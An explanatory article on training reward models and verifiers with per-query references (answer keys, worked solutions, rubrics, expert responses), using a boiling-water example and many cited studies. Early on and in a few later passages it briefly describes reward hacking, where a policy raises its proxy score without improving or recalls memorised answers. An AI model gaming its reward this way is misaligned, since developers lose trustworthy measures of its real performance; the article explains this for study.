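# Training reward models on reference data for each query

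## What is a reward model, and what does a reference for each query add?

A reward model is a model trained to score a language model's responses to queries. Its score substitutes for a human reader's judgment, because training produces many thousands of responses, too many for people to judge each one. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several responses and to train the language model (called the policy in reinforcement learning) to produce good responses more often.

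For some tasks, people can write the reward by hand. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated walker that is rewarded for surviving and moving forward and penalized for control effort. Nobody has such a formula for a clear explanation or a sound legal opinion, so developers train a reward model on examples of good and bad responses. Yu and colleagues describe reward models as proxies for what the designer wants. A policy can raise its score on a proxy without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

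Many reward models receive only the query and the response. That may be enough to judge tone or clarity, but scoring a technical response this way depends on the model's own knowledge of the subject. A reference can supply knowledge the model lacks. It is data tied to one query that shows or states what a good response is, such as a known answer, an expert's response or a list of criteria.

Take the query "At about what temperature does water boil at 2,000 m, and why?", with the reference "about 93 °C, because air pressure is lower". Suppose that a policy produces four responses:

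- **A:** "About 93 °C. Air pressure is lower at that height, so the water's vapour pressure matches it at a lower temperature."
- **B:** "Roughly 200 °F. With less atmosphere pressing down on the pot, bubbles can form before the water gets as hot as it would at the coast."
- **C:** "Water boils at 100 °C. This is a fixed property of the substance, set by the strength of the bonds between its molecules, and altitude does not affect it."
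- **D:** "About 93 °C, because the air is colder up there."

A and B are both right, though B shares almost no words with the reference. C reads well but is wrong. D has the right number but gives a false reason for it. Someone who knows the physics would rank A and B above C and D, while someone who doesn't might well pick C.

### Learning a score from comparisons

The usual training data are preference pairs: two responses to one query, one marked as better. To turn pairs into scores, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests in which each item has a hidden strength. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), where the p's are the strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to a score turns this into a function of the difference between the two scores. With r(x, y)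 for the score of response y to query x, y⁺ for the better response and y⁻ for the worse:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the reward model to make the marked preferences probable, which means minimising, over all pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and C a score of 0.5, the gap is 1, the probability that A beats C is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Swapping the scores lowers the probability to 0.27 and raises the loss to 1.31. Equal scores are a coin flip, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts it, and give a loss of 0.69. Training pushes less to widen a gap as the gap grows. The push is proportional to one minus the probability, which is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and about 0.05 at a gap of 3.

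The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5, so a score of 1.5 does not by itself mean "correct" or even "good". Lambert also points out that the preferred response in a pair is often only better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

The model that computes r is usually a language model with its next-token prediction layer replaced by a linear layer that maps the network's final internal state to a single number. Developers can instead prompt an ordinary language model to assess the responses in words. A model used this way is called a judge, and it may or may not have been specially trained for the task.

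### Using the score, and testing it

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest use of a reward model. The policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. With π for the policy and π₀ for the initial policy, the policy as it stood before this training began, the objective is to maximise

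E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the policy's responses. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy now produces response A twenty times as often as the initial policy did. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty takes about 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 off A's score of 1.5. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the initial one, while a smaller β lets it change more to raise its score, even where the score is wrong.

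Many works, including Lambert's book, call π₀ the "reference policy" or "reference model" and write it π_ref. π₀ is an earlier copy of the policy. It is unrelated to reference data and contains no information about what a good response to a particular query would be.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this step, samples a group of responses to one query and scores each of them. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

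The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the better response higher. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, write it as

accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻) ]

where D is the set of pairs and the bracket counts 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The four boiling-water responses give four clear pairs, since A and B should each beat C and D. A reward model with scores of 1.5 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.5 for C and 1.2 for D gets both of A's pairs right and both of B's wrong. Its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. The measure takes no account of how wide the gaps are, and a reward model can do well on it without ever marking a response as correct or incorrect.

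*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models with higher pairwise accuracy are more useful for Chinese legal tasks. It ranked ten reward models and judges by pairwise accuracy, then had each one choose the best of four responses from a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 50 queries from each of two other legal benchmarks. Ranking them by the results of their choices gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Taking a single response at random gave an average result of 51.0. The best model or judge raised this to 54.3, and the worst left it at 50.9. With only 100 queries, small differences between adjacent ranks mean little, but the overall ordering is unlikely to be due to chance. Best-of-4 is also a mild test, because Qwen3-4B does not change in response to the scores.

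### The reference as an input

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that a reward from a carefully calibrated judge, working without reference answers, raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, by 4.65 points on a mathematics test. On 1,758 training problems that the model mostly failed, the same reward still helped, but less than a reward based on the answer key. A reference may therefore matter most on queries that are hard for the policy, where a judge is also likely to be unreliable.

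The most direct way to use a reference is to supply it when scoring a response. The score becomes r(x, reference, y), and the model that computes it is called a reference-reading reward model. The crudest version is a fixed rule. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a reward of 1 when the response is equivalent to the reference, with some allowance for formatting, and 0 otherwise.

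Applied to the temperature in the four responses, such a rule gives A and D a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0. B also gets 0 unless the rule converts Fahrenheit. If it does, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and GRPO turns them into advantages of about 0.58 for A, B and D and −1.73 for C. Training then reinforces D's "colder air" as strongly as A's account of pressure.

A judge that receives the reference can do better on both counts, because it can recognise B as a paraphrase and compare D's reason with the stated one. How much the reference helps depends on what the prompt asks for and what the reference contains. *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a 2026 work on reward modelling for mathematics, gives the judge the reference answer as extra context but still prompts it to evaluate the entire response. If the reference here had been only "93 °C", the judge would have needed its own knowledge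 of physics to catch the error in D's reason.

Yan and colleagues measured how much a reference improves a judge's accuracy. Their benchmark has 1,000 queries, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and the judge labels responses one at a time as right or wrong. Qwen3-32B, prompted as a judge, was right 95.8% of the time with the reference and 78.9% without it. The smallest judge in the comparison, Llama-3.2-1B, gained nothing (44.2% with, 44.5% without), so a judge needs some competence to benefit from a reference.

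The legal results are less uniform. With references, the pairwise accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 86.9% to 91.8%. It rose from 87.5% to 96.1% on tasks such as predicting the sentence or outcome of a case, but only from 82.7% to 85.5% on drafting legal documents. Two of the other four judges did worse at drafting with the reference. A document can be good in many ways, and a single example may mislead a judge about documents that are good in other ways. Some of the overall gain also comes from the test's design, since annotators had used the same reference answers to write the criteria behind the preference labels.

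The drawback is that every query the reward model scores needs a reference, and most queries from ordinary users have none.

### The reference as a source of labels

Developers can instead use references only to prepare the training data. A person or judge compares responses with the reference and marks the better one, and a reward model then learns r(x, y) from these pairs. The trained model is a reference-free reward model, so it can score responses to any query.

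For the boiling-water query, the pair that ranks B over C is the most instructive, because it teaches the reward model to prefer a correct response that looks nothing like the reference to a fluent one that is false. A rule that matched words could not have taught that. But the reference is not part of the reward model's input when it scores responses. For a new query about 3,000 m, the model must either have the physics in its weights or rely on whatever surface features went with good responses in training.

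D counts as correct if the labeller checks only the final number. Then no training pair ranks A above D, and a pair that ranks D above C raises the score of D's false explanation. Lambert notes the same limit in reward models trained on final-answer correctness, because that training does not capture reasoning errors. Huang and colleagues guarded against this in their benchmark by rewriting most of the queries to ask for an analysis before the final answer, since the reasoning often contains mistakes that can't be seen in the answer. Annotators checked both the analysis and the answer.

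They also trained reward models on labels of this kind. For each query, they sampled six responses from two models, used GPT-5.2 to score them against the reference, and kept the highest and lowest scoring responses as a pair, which gave about 39,000 pairs. Qwen3-8B trained on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss reached 73.0% pairwise accuracy without seeing the reference. The untrained Qwen3-8B, prompted as a judge with the reference, reached 82.3%. With a weaker starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the trained version was slightly more accurate than the prompted judge, at 72.6% against 71.1%.

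### The reference as an example of the good class

A reward model can be trained without anyone labelling responses. Yu and colleagues trace this approach to research on learning from demonstrations, where the designer has recordings of an expert but no reward. A discriminator, a model that sorts inputs into two classes, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's. Its loss is −log D(expert example) − log(1 − D(policy output)), where D is the probability it assigns to the input being the expert's. The policy receives a high reward when D is high for its output. For language models, the references serve as the expert examples.

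The discriminator is trained with the reference in the good class and all four responses in the other, including the two that deserve full marks, because nobody compares the responses or labels which are right. A shares its number and much of its wording with the reference, so the discriminator can hardly lower A's score without lowering the reference's too. B has no such protection. C may score low because references for other queries rarely contain the claim that conditions make no difference, or simply because it is longer than a typical reference, and the reward alone does not show which. D is the hardest case because, much like the reference, it is short and has the right number and a "because". To separate D from the reference, the discriminator would have to detect the difference between "colder" and "lower pressure", and training encourages this only if the policy makes that mistake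 often enough for detecting it to reduce the loss. The signal also changes during training, and once the policy's responses are indistinguishable from the references, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for everything.

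## What kinds of reference data are used, and where do they come from?

The boiling-water reference contains a number and a reason. Many references contain only the number, and others run to several pages. The table lists the common kinds, roughly ordered by how much information they contain, with an example of each for the same query.

| Kind of reference | Example for the boiling-water query | What it leaves out |
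| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer | "93 °C" | The reasoning |
| Worked solution | Air pressure at 2,000 m is about 80 kPa, and water's vapour pressure reaches 80 kPa at about 93 °C | Other valid methods |
| Expert's full response | A physics teacher's explanation | Which parts matter and which are the teacher's habits |
| Preferred response | The response that readers chose over another | Why they chose it, and whether it is correct |
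| Ranked responses | A, B, D, C, from best to worst | How large the gaps are, and where "good" begins |
| Source passages | An encyclopedia article on boiling points | What to select from it, and whether it is accurate |
| Rubric | "Gives about 93 °C or the equivalent" (3 points); "Attributes the change to lower air pressure" (3 points) | Any merit or fault that nobody listed |

### Final answers

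Exams and contests are a convenient source of final answers because the organisers have already written the questions and the answer key. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the training set DeepScaleR, which has about 40,000 problems from past olympiads and other mathematics contests. A program extracts the final expression from the policy's response and checks whether it equals the reference answer, numerically or symbolically.

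Developers who collect such problems spend their effort cleaning them rather than writing them. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, describes a data set whose makers used a language model to extract each answer, then removed duplicates and problems with unverifiable answers. Answer keys can also be wrong, as *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports of its own training data. Huang and colleagues warn that some exam material is not free to reuse, and at least 12,000 of the questions that Yan and colleagues drew on carry a non-commercial licence.

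Final answers suit tasks where a correct response must end in one particular number, word or option, which excludes many exam questions. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the multi-subject questions they examined had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. The average reference is one word long in GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and 1.3 words long in MATH, a harder set. Su and colleagues instead collected 773,000 question-answer pairs from Chinese educational websites, where the references often include explanations or cover several sub-questions. The average reference in their high-school test sample was 54 words long.

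For other subjects they used ExamQA, a set of 638,000 college-level multiple-choice questions written by experts, and deleted the wrong options to make the questions open-ended. This is a cheap way to get expert references on law, medicine or economics. But deleting the options may change what the reference means, since the best of four options is not always the only right answer to the open-ended question.

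### Worked solutions

If the task is to explain something, the letter of the correct option is of little use as a reference. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) trained a model to explain questions from Italy's medical school entrance exam, so its data pair each question and answer with a written rationale. For embodied reasoning, the reasoning of systems that act in the physical world, *VeriFine* (2026) uses chains of reasoning that experts have verified. A trained model scores the policy's reasoning against them.

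A worked solution is enough to show that response D's "colder air" is wrong, but it gives only one way to reach the answer. A student who got 93 °C from a table of boiling points would use almost none of the same steps.

### Experts' full responses

Professional tasks rarely come with an answer key, so someone has to do them to produce a reference. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each consisting of a request and the document, spreadsheet or other product that an expert made in response. The experts had 14 years of experience on average, the average task took seven hours, and each task went through about five human reviews. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports a median of only 2.34 hours for GDPval, so a minority of long tasks probably raises the average. *Joules-to-GDP* also adds 83 tasks with a median of four hours, each with one expert product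 made without AI and one made with it.

Smaller tasks cost less but still take hours. *PLawBench* (2026) had 39 legal experts write queries and reference answers, which took about three hours and cost more than 100 RMB (roughly $14) per question. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents research and produce documents, also estimates three hours per task. At $15 an hour, with one person per task, 110 tasks would cost $4,950 before platform fees, or $45 each. At $45 per task, a set as large as DeepScaleR would cost $1.8 million.

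An expert's response covers content, structure and tone together, which makes it useful for tasks where all three matter. But nothing in the response separates what the task required from what that expert happened to do.

### Preferred and ranked responses

The preferred responses in existing preference pairs can serve as references. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) reused the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset this way in *Learning from Reference Answers*. The dataset has 74,000 training entries for 38,000 distinct queries, with labels for helpfulness and safety. They dropped every entry without at least one safe response, which left 41,000. Each query could then have two references, one chosen for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Reusing old labels requires no new annotation, but a preferred response was only judged better than one alternative, and Zhao and colleagues found that some of their references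 were poor.

A response that has beaten several others is a somewhat safer choice. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers compared four responses to each question, which gives six pairs and, if the judgments are consistent, a ranking. Workers could declare a tie, and dropping the ties left 14,981 pairs for training. The comparisons took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, while writing a response took people about 15 minutes. However, all four responses came from one model, and the best of them may still be wrong.

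### Source passages

For questions of fact, the reference can be a text that the response must agree with. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a model trained to answer questions and support its answers with quotes from web pages. A search engine found the pages, and human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote was sufficient support. Passages are easy to collect this way, but a response can agree with its source and still be false, as Menick and colleagues saw on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

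Wu and colleagues gave their annotators a source text and a written reference together. Their questions came from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions with human-written responses of about 65 words. For each question, a worker saw Wikipedia passages, the human-written reference and one response from a language model. The worker then:

- highlighted anything irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent;
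- highlighted claims that the passages contradicted or did not support;
- listed missing information;
- edited the response to fix these faults.

Under the instructions, a response should include any answer found in the passages, even if the reference lacked it, but not an answer found only in the reference, because the reference's writer might have worked from other passages. A response had to include background information only if it appeared in both the passages and the reference.

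Wu and colleagues say that this kind of annotation doesn't need a written reference. They supplied one so that their workers would interpret the ambiguous questions as ASQA's writers had, which made it fair to compare their method with models trained on ASQA's responses. The reward models trained on these labels don't receive the reference when they score.

On 300 responses that two workers annotated separately, the workers agreed about factual errors in 92% of sentences, about irrelevance, repetition and incoherence in 83% of sub-sentences, and about completeness in 85% of responses. This would fit with facts being easier to settle than relevance, although the three figures count different units and are not strictly comparable.

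### Rubrics

A rubric lists what a grader should look for, so it can accept very different responses, but writing one from scratch takes experts a long time. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had 38 annotators write 80 tasks for *ProfBench* in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, with about 15 to 60 criteria for each, and barred them from using language models. Each task took 10 to 20 hours, including writing the query and grading three responses. Reviewers sent back 41.4% of the criteria for improvement at some stage.

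Other projects use experts mainly as editors. For *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a senior auditor wrote example rubrics, a language model extended the pattern to the remaining tasks, and licensed accountants revised the results. Auditors spent just over 1,100 hours on the whole benchmark. For *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts reviewed about 32,000 criteria for 1,051 candidate tasks and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria. Human reviewers did not check later changes to the rubrics.

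In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used only language models to write rubrics for about 110,000 queries. The models worked from sample responses. The rubrics for medical and writing queries average more than 30 criteria each.

### Fixing correctness and illustrating quality

Some references, such as "93 °C", define the correct answer, so a response that disagrees with them is wrong. Others only illustrate quality, and a response can differ from them and be just as good or better. For example, a teacher's explanation of boiling may open with a story about cooking pasta in the mountains, but a response doesn't need that story to be good.

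*Reasoning over mathematical objects* applies a similar distinction to whole tasks. It classifies mathematics and code as verifiable because they have objective criteria for correctness, and open-ended chat as non-verifiable because it has no definitive reference. But a single reference can determine the correct answer on some points, as the teacher's explanation does for the temperature and the cause, and serve as an example on the rest.

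GDPval shows that an expert's work can be a poor definition of the right response. Other experts compared model outputs with the expert's work without being told which was which. They rated 47.6% of the outputs from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 comparison, as equal to or better than the expert's work. A reward for resembling that work would have penalised many of these outputs for being different. The graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so which response was better was often a matter of opinion.

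A reward model can therefore mark down good responses that take another approach if it treats an illustration as a definition, or let errors through if it treats a definition as one example among many. The legal judges that did worse at drafting when they had a reference may have made the first mistake.

Some designers build the distinction into the reference. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, starts each rubric from a physician's original reply. Physicians then revise or remove criteria that are too specific to that reply, so that other clinically acceptable responses can score well. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes the distinction between criteria within a single rubric. A program checks some criteria against known targets, such as a time or a list. A judge uses a reference text to assess the rest, such as whether a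 response conveys the same meaning in other words.

### References written by models

Language models now write many references, usually because people are too slow or expensive. Menick and colleagues wanted examples of answers with quotations but considered human demonstrations costly, so they prompted a language model for tens of thousands of candidates and had contractors pick out the good ones, which gave about 5,000. Zhao and colleagues used a model for the judging as well. To make a second set of references for their 38,000 queries, they had Llama-3.3-70B write two responses to each query and decide which was more helpful and which was more harmless.

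Models can also supply final answers. *QueST* (2025) generates new programming problems, which have no known correct outputs. It runs several solutions by Qwen3-8B on each test input, discards test cases on which more than half of the solutions fail to run, and takes the most common output as the expected one. If most of the solutions make the same mistake, the wrong output becomes the reference.

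Model-written references make judges more consistent. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), average agreement between pairs of judges, across 11 open models, rose from 76.6% to 81.4% when they had a reference. Agreement alone is weak evidence of quality, because judges who read the same flawed reference can reach the same wrong verdict. The paper also reports that accuracy rose, and that stronger judges improved further when people had edited the references.

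A model that writes the references may also gain an unfair advantage when it is scored against them. Wang and colleagues point to DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports for which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference responses. They report that the same model then scored far above the others, with more than 48.5 out of 50 on each of four scales. Gemini 2.5 Pro may simply have written good reports, but we can't tell from a comparison with its own work whether the scores reflect quality or similarity to the references.

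### References the policy has already seen

Public exams and benchmarks circulate widely online, so a policy's earlier training data may already include the reference for a query. The policy can then get full marks for a final answer by recalling it instead of working it out.

Researchers mostly guard against this by keeping data sets separate. Su and colleagues excluded the 40,000 queries used for their reward model from the policy's later training data. Huang and colleagues removed training examples that closely resembled their benchmark, and Wang and colleagues planned to keep half of ProfBench private. *Cooper* (2025) trained a reward model on 5,917 mathematics problems from seven data sets, including one chosen because its problems were written recently.

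Training and test data are hard to keep separate across projects because the projects draw on the same few sources. *Cooper*'s training problems include OlympiadBench and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, all of which *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses to test policies. Yan and colleagues took questions from their source data sets without distinguishing between training and test questions. Filtering later data also cannot undo what a policy was exposed to in pretraining, and none of these precautions measures how much of a policy's reward comes from memory.

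## How do known answers train a reward model to tell right from wrong?

An answer key can supply the labels for training a reward model, or it can be given to the model as an input whenever it scores a response. Both kinds of model can be trained on the same queries, sampled responses and verdicts, but they need different skills. If a query asks for the boiling point of water at 2,000 m, a model without the key has to have learned the temperature, while a model with the key only has to recognize that 200 °F and 93 °C are about the same.

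### Marking responses by their final answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used an answer key to mark solutions to school mathematics problems. They trained a reward model on the marks and called it a verifier. GSM8K, the data set they released with it, has about 7,500 training problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so the key was rarely wrong. The procedure was:

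1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model on the written solutions, for two passes through the data.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all, and mark a solution as correct if its final answer matches the key.
3. Train a second GPT-3 model on these marks to output the probability that a solution is correct.

On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. This improved results over fine-tuning alone by about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Cobbe and colleagues trained the first model for only two passes over the data because its solutions became too similar with more training.

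This kind of classifier commonly uses cross-entropy loss. If p is the predicted probability that a response is correct, the loss is −log p when the response is marked "correct" and −log(1 − p) when it is marked "incorrect". Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, p can be interpreted on its own. A well-trained model that outputs 0.9 predicts that nine in ten such responses have the right final answer.

With "93 °C" as the key for the boiling-water query, these marks match the rewards from a fixed rule, so D counts as correct despite its false reason. Suppose the reward model has learned enough physics to give D only a 0.3 probability of being correct. The loss on D is −log 0.3, or 1.20, and training pushes the probability up. If D had been marked "incorrect", the loss would have been only 0.36. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that their method marks some solutions as correct even though their reasoning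 is flawed.

This does more damage the more often bad reasoning ends in a right answer. Their verifier makes a prediction after every token (a word or part of a word), not just at the end. Take a version of D that puts the reason first: "The air is colder up there, so water boils at about 93 °C." At the word "colder", the response has not yet given an answer, so the best prediction is the share of responses with this beginning that end correctly. If only 20 in 100 do, the model learns to output about 0.2 at that point and to raise the probability once "93 °C" appears.

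Verifiers that predicted after every token learned more slowly than those that predicted once per solution, but ended up more accurate. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the extra predictions encourage the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising final answers. Memorising works during training because all the correct solutions to a problem share the same answer. With small training sets the verifier did not help, which they attribute to this kind of overfitting.

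Even with enough data, the verifier may not have checked the reasoning thoroughly. A large policy with a small verifier did much better than a small policy with a large verifier, which suggested to Cobbe and colleagues that verifiers often rely on coarse cues.

Later verifiers give their verdict in words. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes a language model trained to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, with the probability of "Yes" as its score. A second version writes out its checks before the verdict. When a 9-billion-parameter verifier of this kind chose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. When scoring, the verifier received only the question and the solution, so it had to find any mistakes without the answer key.

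### Keeping the best and worst of several responses

A right-or-wrong mark suits arithmetic better than law, where a response can be partly right. For their legal data, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score responses on a finer scale, then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each query. About 33,000 of the 39,000 pairs come from judicial exam questions and 6,000 from LegalDelta, an existing set of legal training data. The researchers kept simple items, such as multiple-choice questions, below 30% of the total.

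Keeping only the highest and lowest scores makes it likely that the preferred response really is better, but it also discards the closest comparisons. If a judge with the full boiling-water reference gave A 10 points, B 9, D 5 and C 1, A and C would form the pair. D lost five points for its false reason, but it isn't in the training data, so the reward model learns nothing about that mistake.

Huang and colleagues trained two types of reward model on the pairs. One was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and outputs a single number. The other compares two responses in writing and names the better one. It was trained with GRPO and rewarded for choosing the response labeled as better. The table compares their pairwise accuracy with that of the same base models without extra training.

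| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted judge, no reference | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Prompted judge, with the reference | 82.3% | 71.1% |
| Trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, no reference | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Trained to compare in writing, no reference | 79.0% | 70.8% |

The test has 1,331 pairs, so chance can move one of these figures by about two points in either direction. Training clearly helped Qwen2.5-7B, by five to seven points. On Qwen3-8B, the written comparisons gained about three points and the Bradley-Terry version lost nearly three. The loss may have occurred because the Bradley-Terry version outputs only a number, so it can't use Qwen3-8B's ability to reason at length before giving a verdict.

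Training on all 39,000 pairs instead of only the 6,000 LegalDelta pairs raised the scores of three of the four trained models by 2.8 to 7.0 points, but the fourth, the Bradley-Terry version of Qwen2.5-7B, stayed at about 73%.

Training on the pairs did not improve Qwen3-8B's score on questions of legal knowledge, such as reciting a statute. It scored 76.5% before training and 74.5% after learning to compare in writing, while the untrained model scored 88.4% with the reference in its prompt. This difference accounts for nearly all of the overall gap between 79.0% and 82.3%. On drafting legal documents, the trained model scored higher, at 75.4% against 69.0%. The likely reason is that training on one set of questions can improve how a model compares documents, but cannot supply the statute that a different question asks about.

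Huang and colleagues conclude that training a legal reward model is not easy. They recommend prompting a strong general model instead, and including the reference in the prompt if there is one.

### Marking each step against a worked solution

If the reference is a worked solution, it can also show which steps of a response are wrong. Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2026), in *SPARE*, have a language model make this comparison. The model receives the question, the worked solution and the response, together with five examples of how to mark. For each step of the response, it:

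- lists the parts of the worked solution, the question or the response itself that bear on the step;
- explains whether the step is right;
- names the type of error, if there is one;
- marks the step as right or wrong.

Steps do not always match one to one, because a response may combine two steps of the worked solution into one or spread one step over several. About 20% of the steps that Rizvi and colleagues checked by hand had to be compared with more than one other step.

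In the boiling-water example, D's temperature agrees with the worked solution, but its claim about colder air doesn't appear there. That alone should not make the claim wrong, because the method is meant to accept other valid ways of reaching the answer. To mark D's reason as an error, the language model must compare it with the cause given in the worked solution and find that the two are not equivalent.

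These marks then train a reward model that works without the worked solution. With zᵢ equal to 1 if step i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and pᵢ for the predicted probability that it is right, the loss is

loss = −Σᵢ [ zᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

The model's prediction at the last step is the score for the whole response. Rizvi and colleagues chose this over the lowest step score or the product of all the step scores because it gave better results. The drawback is that a false step in the middle lowers the score only if it also lowers the prediction at the last step.

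Llama-3 8B, which marked steps using a worked solution in the main experiments, agreed with human marks on 87.5% of steps in 30 GSM8K examples and 76.2% in 56 examples from the harder MATH set. It was too lenient, catching only about 70% of the steps that people had marked wrong. A rival method doesn't use the worked solution. Instead, a model finishes the response many times from each step, and the step is marked by how often those continuations reach the known answer. This method was about as accurate (87.3% and 76.4%) but used 2.3 times as many tokens on MATH.

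The reward models trained on step marks were better at choosing among 20 responses than those trained on final answers alone. With the better of two selection methods for each, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 80.3% on GSM8K, from 23.8% to 24.1% on 500 MATH problems, and from 41.7% to 43.7% on a test of spatial reasoning. Rizvi and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant, but most are small.

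They also tested whether the reward models could find the first mistake in a solution, using the ProcessBench benchmark. Their version of Llama-3 8B recognised 91.6% of the fully correct MATH solutions but found the first error in only 6.1% of the flawed ones. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model found the first error in 16.0%. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on human step marks found it in 48.0%, though that model had about six times as much training data and a different starting model. A reward model that misses so many errors would probably also accept D's colder air, even if the marks it learned from were right about D.

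### Why string matching rejects correct answers

A reward model that receives the key when it scores does not have to solve the problem, but it has to recognise the answer in whatever form the policy writes it. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, give three correct answers that a rule rejected:

| Known answer | Policy's answer | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.9 J | 4.9 N·m | Another name for the same unit |
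| x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t | 4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t | No variable names |
| 30.0 torr, 26.3 torr | A sentence giving 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol | Added words and a different rounding |

The rule was Math-Verify, a widely used program that compares mathematical expressions more flexibly than a character-by-character match. Programmers can add a conversion for joules or Fahrenheit, but each subject adds new units, notations and synonyms. Multiple-choice answers are also hard to match when a policy writes out the text of an option instead of its letter.

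On a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini-2.0-Flash had accepted, the rule-based Math-Verify accepted 22.2% and a small trained verifier accepted 78.7%. The comparison favors the trained verifier because it was trained on Gemini's verdicts. A verifier that accepted every answer would have scored 100% on this sample, so the figures don't measure how often the trained verifier accepts wrong answers. They do show that Math-Verify missed many correct answers written in another form.

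Yan and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's developers used rules to prevent reward hacking, while the developers of Seed1.5-Thinking, another large reasoning model, used a trained model to get more precise rewards.

### Training a verifier to recognise equivalent answers

A trained verifier takes as input the query, the known answer, and all or part of the policy's response. The query determines what counts as equivalent. For example, "26.32" matches "26.3" if the answer should be given to one decimal place, but not if it should be exact. People can label the training data, but using a stronger language model is cheaper when there are hundreds of thousands of responses to mark.

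Ma and colleagues obtained their labels while cleaning their data. They collected questions with short answers from educational websites and had Gemini-2.0-Flash write eight solutions to each. They removed the questions it got right all eight times, which were too easy to be useful, and those it never got right, which were often faulty. This left about 230,000 questions. They then used the solutions and Gemini's verdicts to train a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on every response during reinforcement learning. The verifier writes a short chain of reasoning and ends with "true" or "false".

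Su and colleagues collected their training data during reinforcement learning. While a Qwen2.5-7B policy trained on 40,000 queries, it produced four responses to each, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether each response matched the reference answer. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on the 160,000 judgments. Because the policy was changing as it trained, the responses varied in quality and often had untidy formatting, which may have prepared the verifier for the responses it would judge in later training.

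This verifier gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. Its score can be either 1 or 0, or the probability it assigns to a positive verdict. If the verifier assigns an 80% probability to B's "Roughly 200 °F" being a match, B gets 0.8 instead of 1. In mathematics, the two kinds of score worked about equally well. On questions from other subjects, using the probability produced better policies with two of the three reinforcement learning algorithms and made no difference with the third. The share of test questions answered correctly was 31.2% instead of 27.3% with one algorithm, and 30.0% instead of 28.1% with another.

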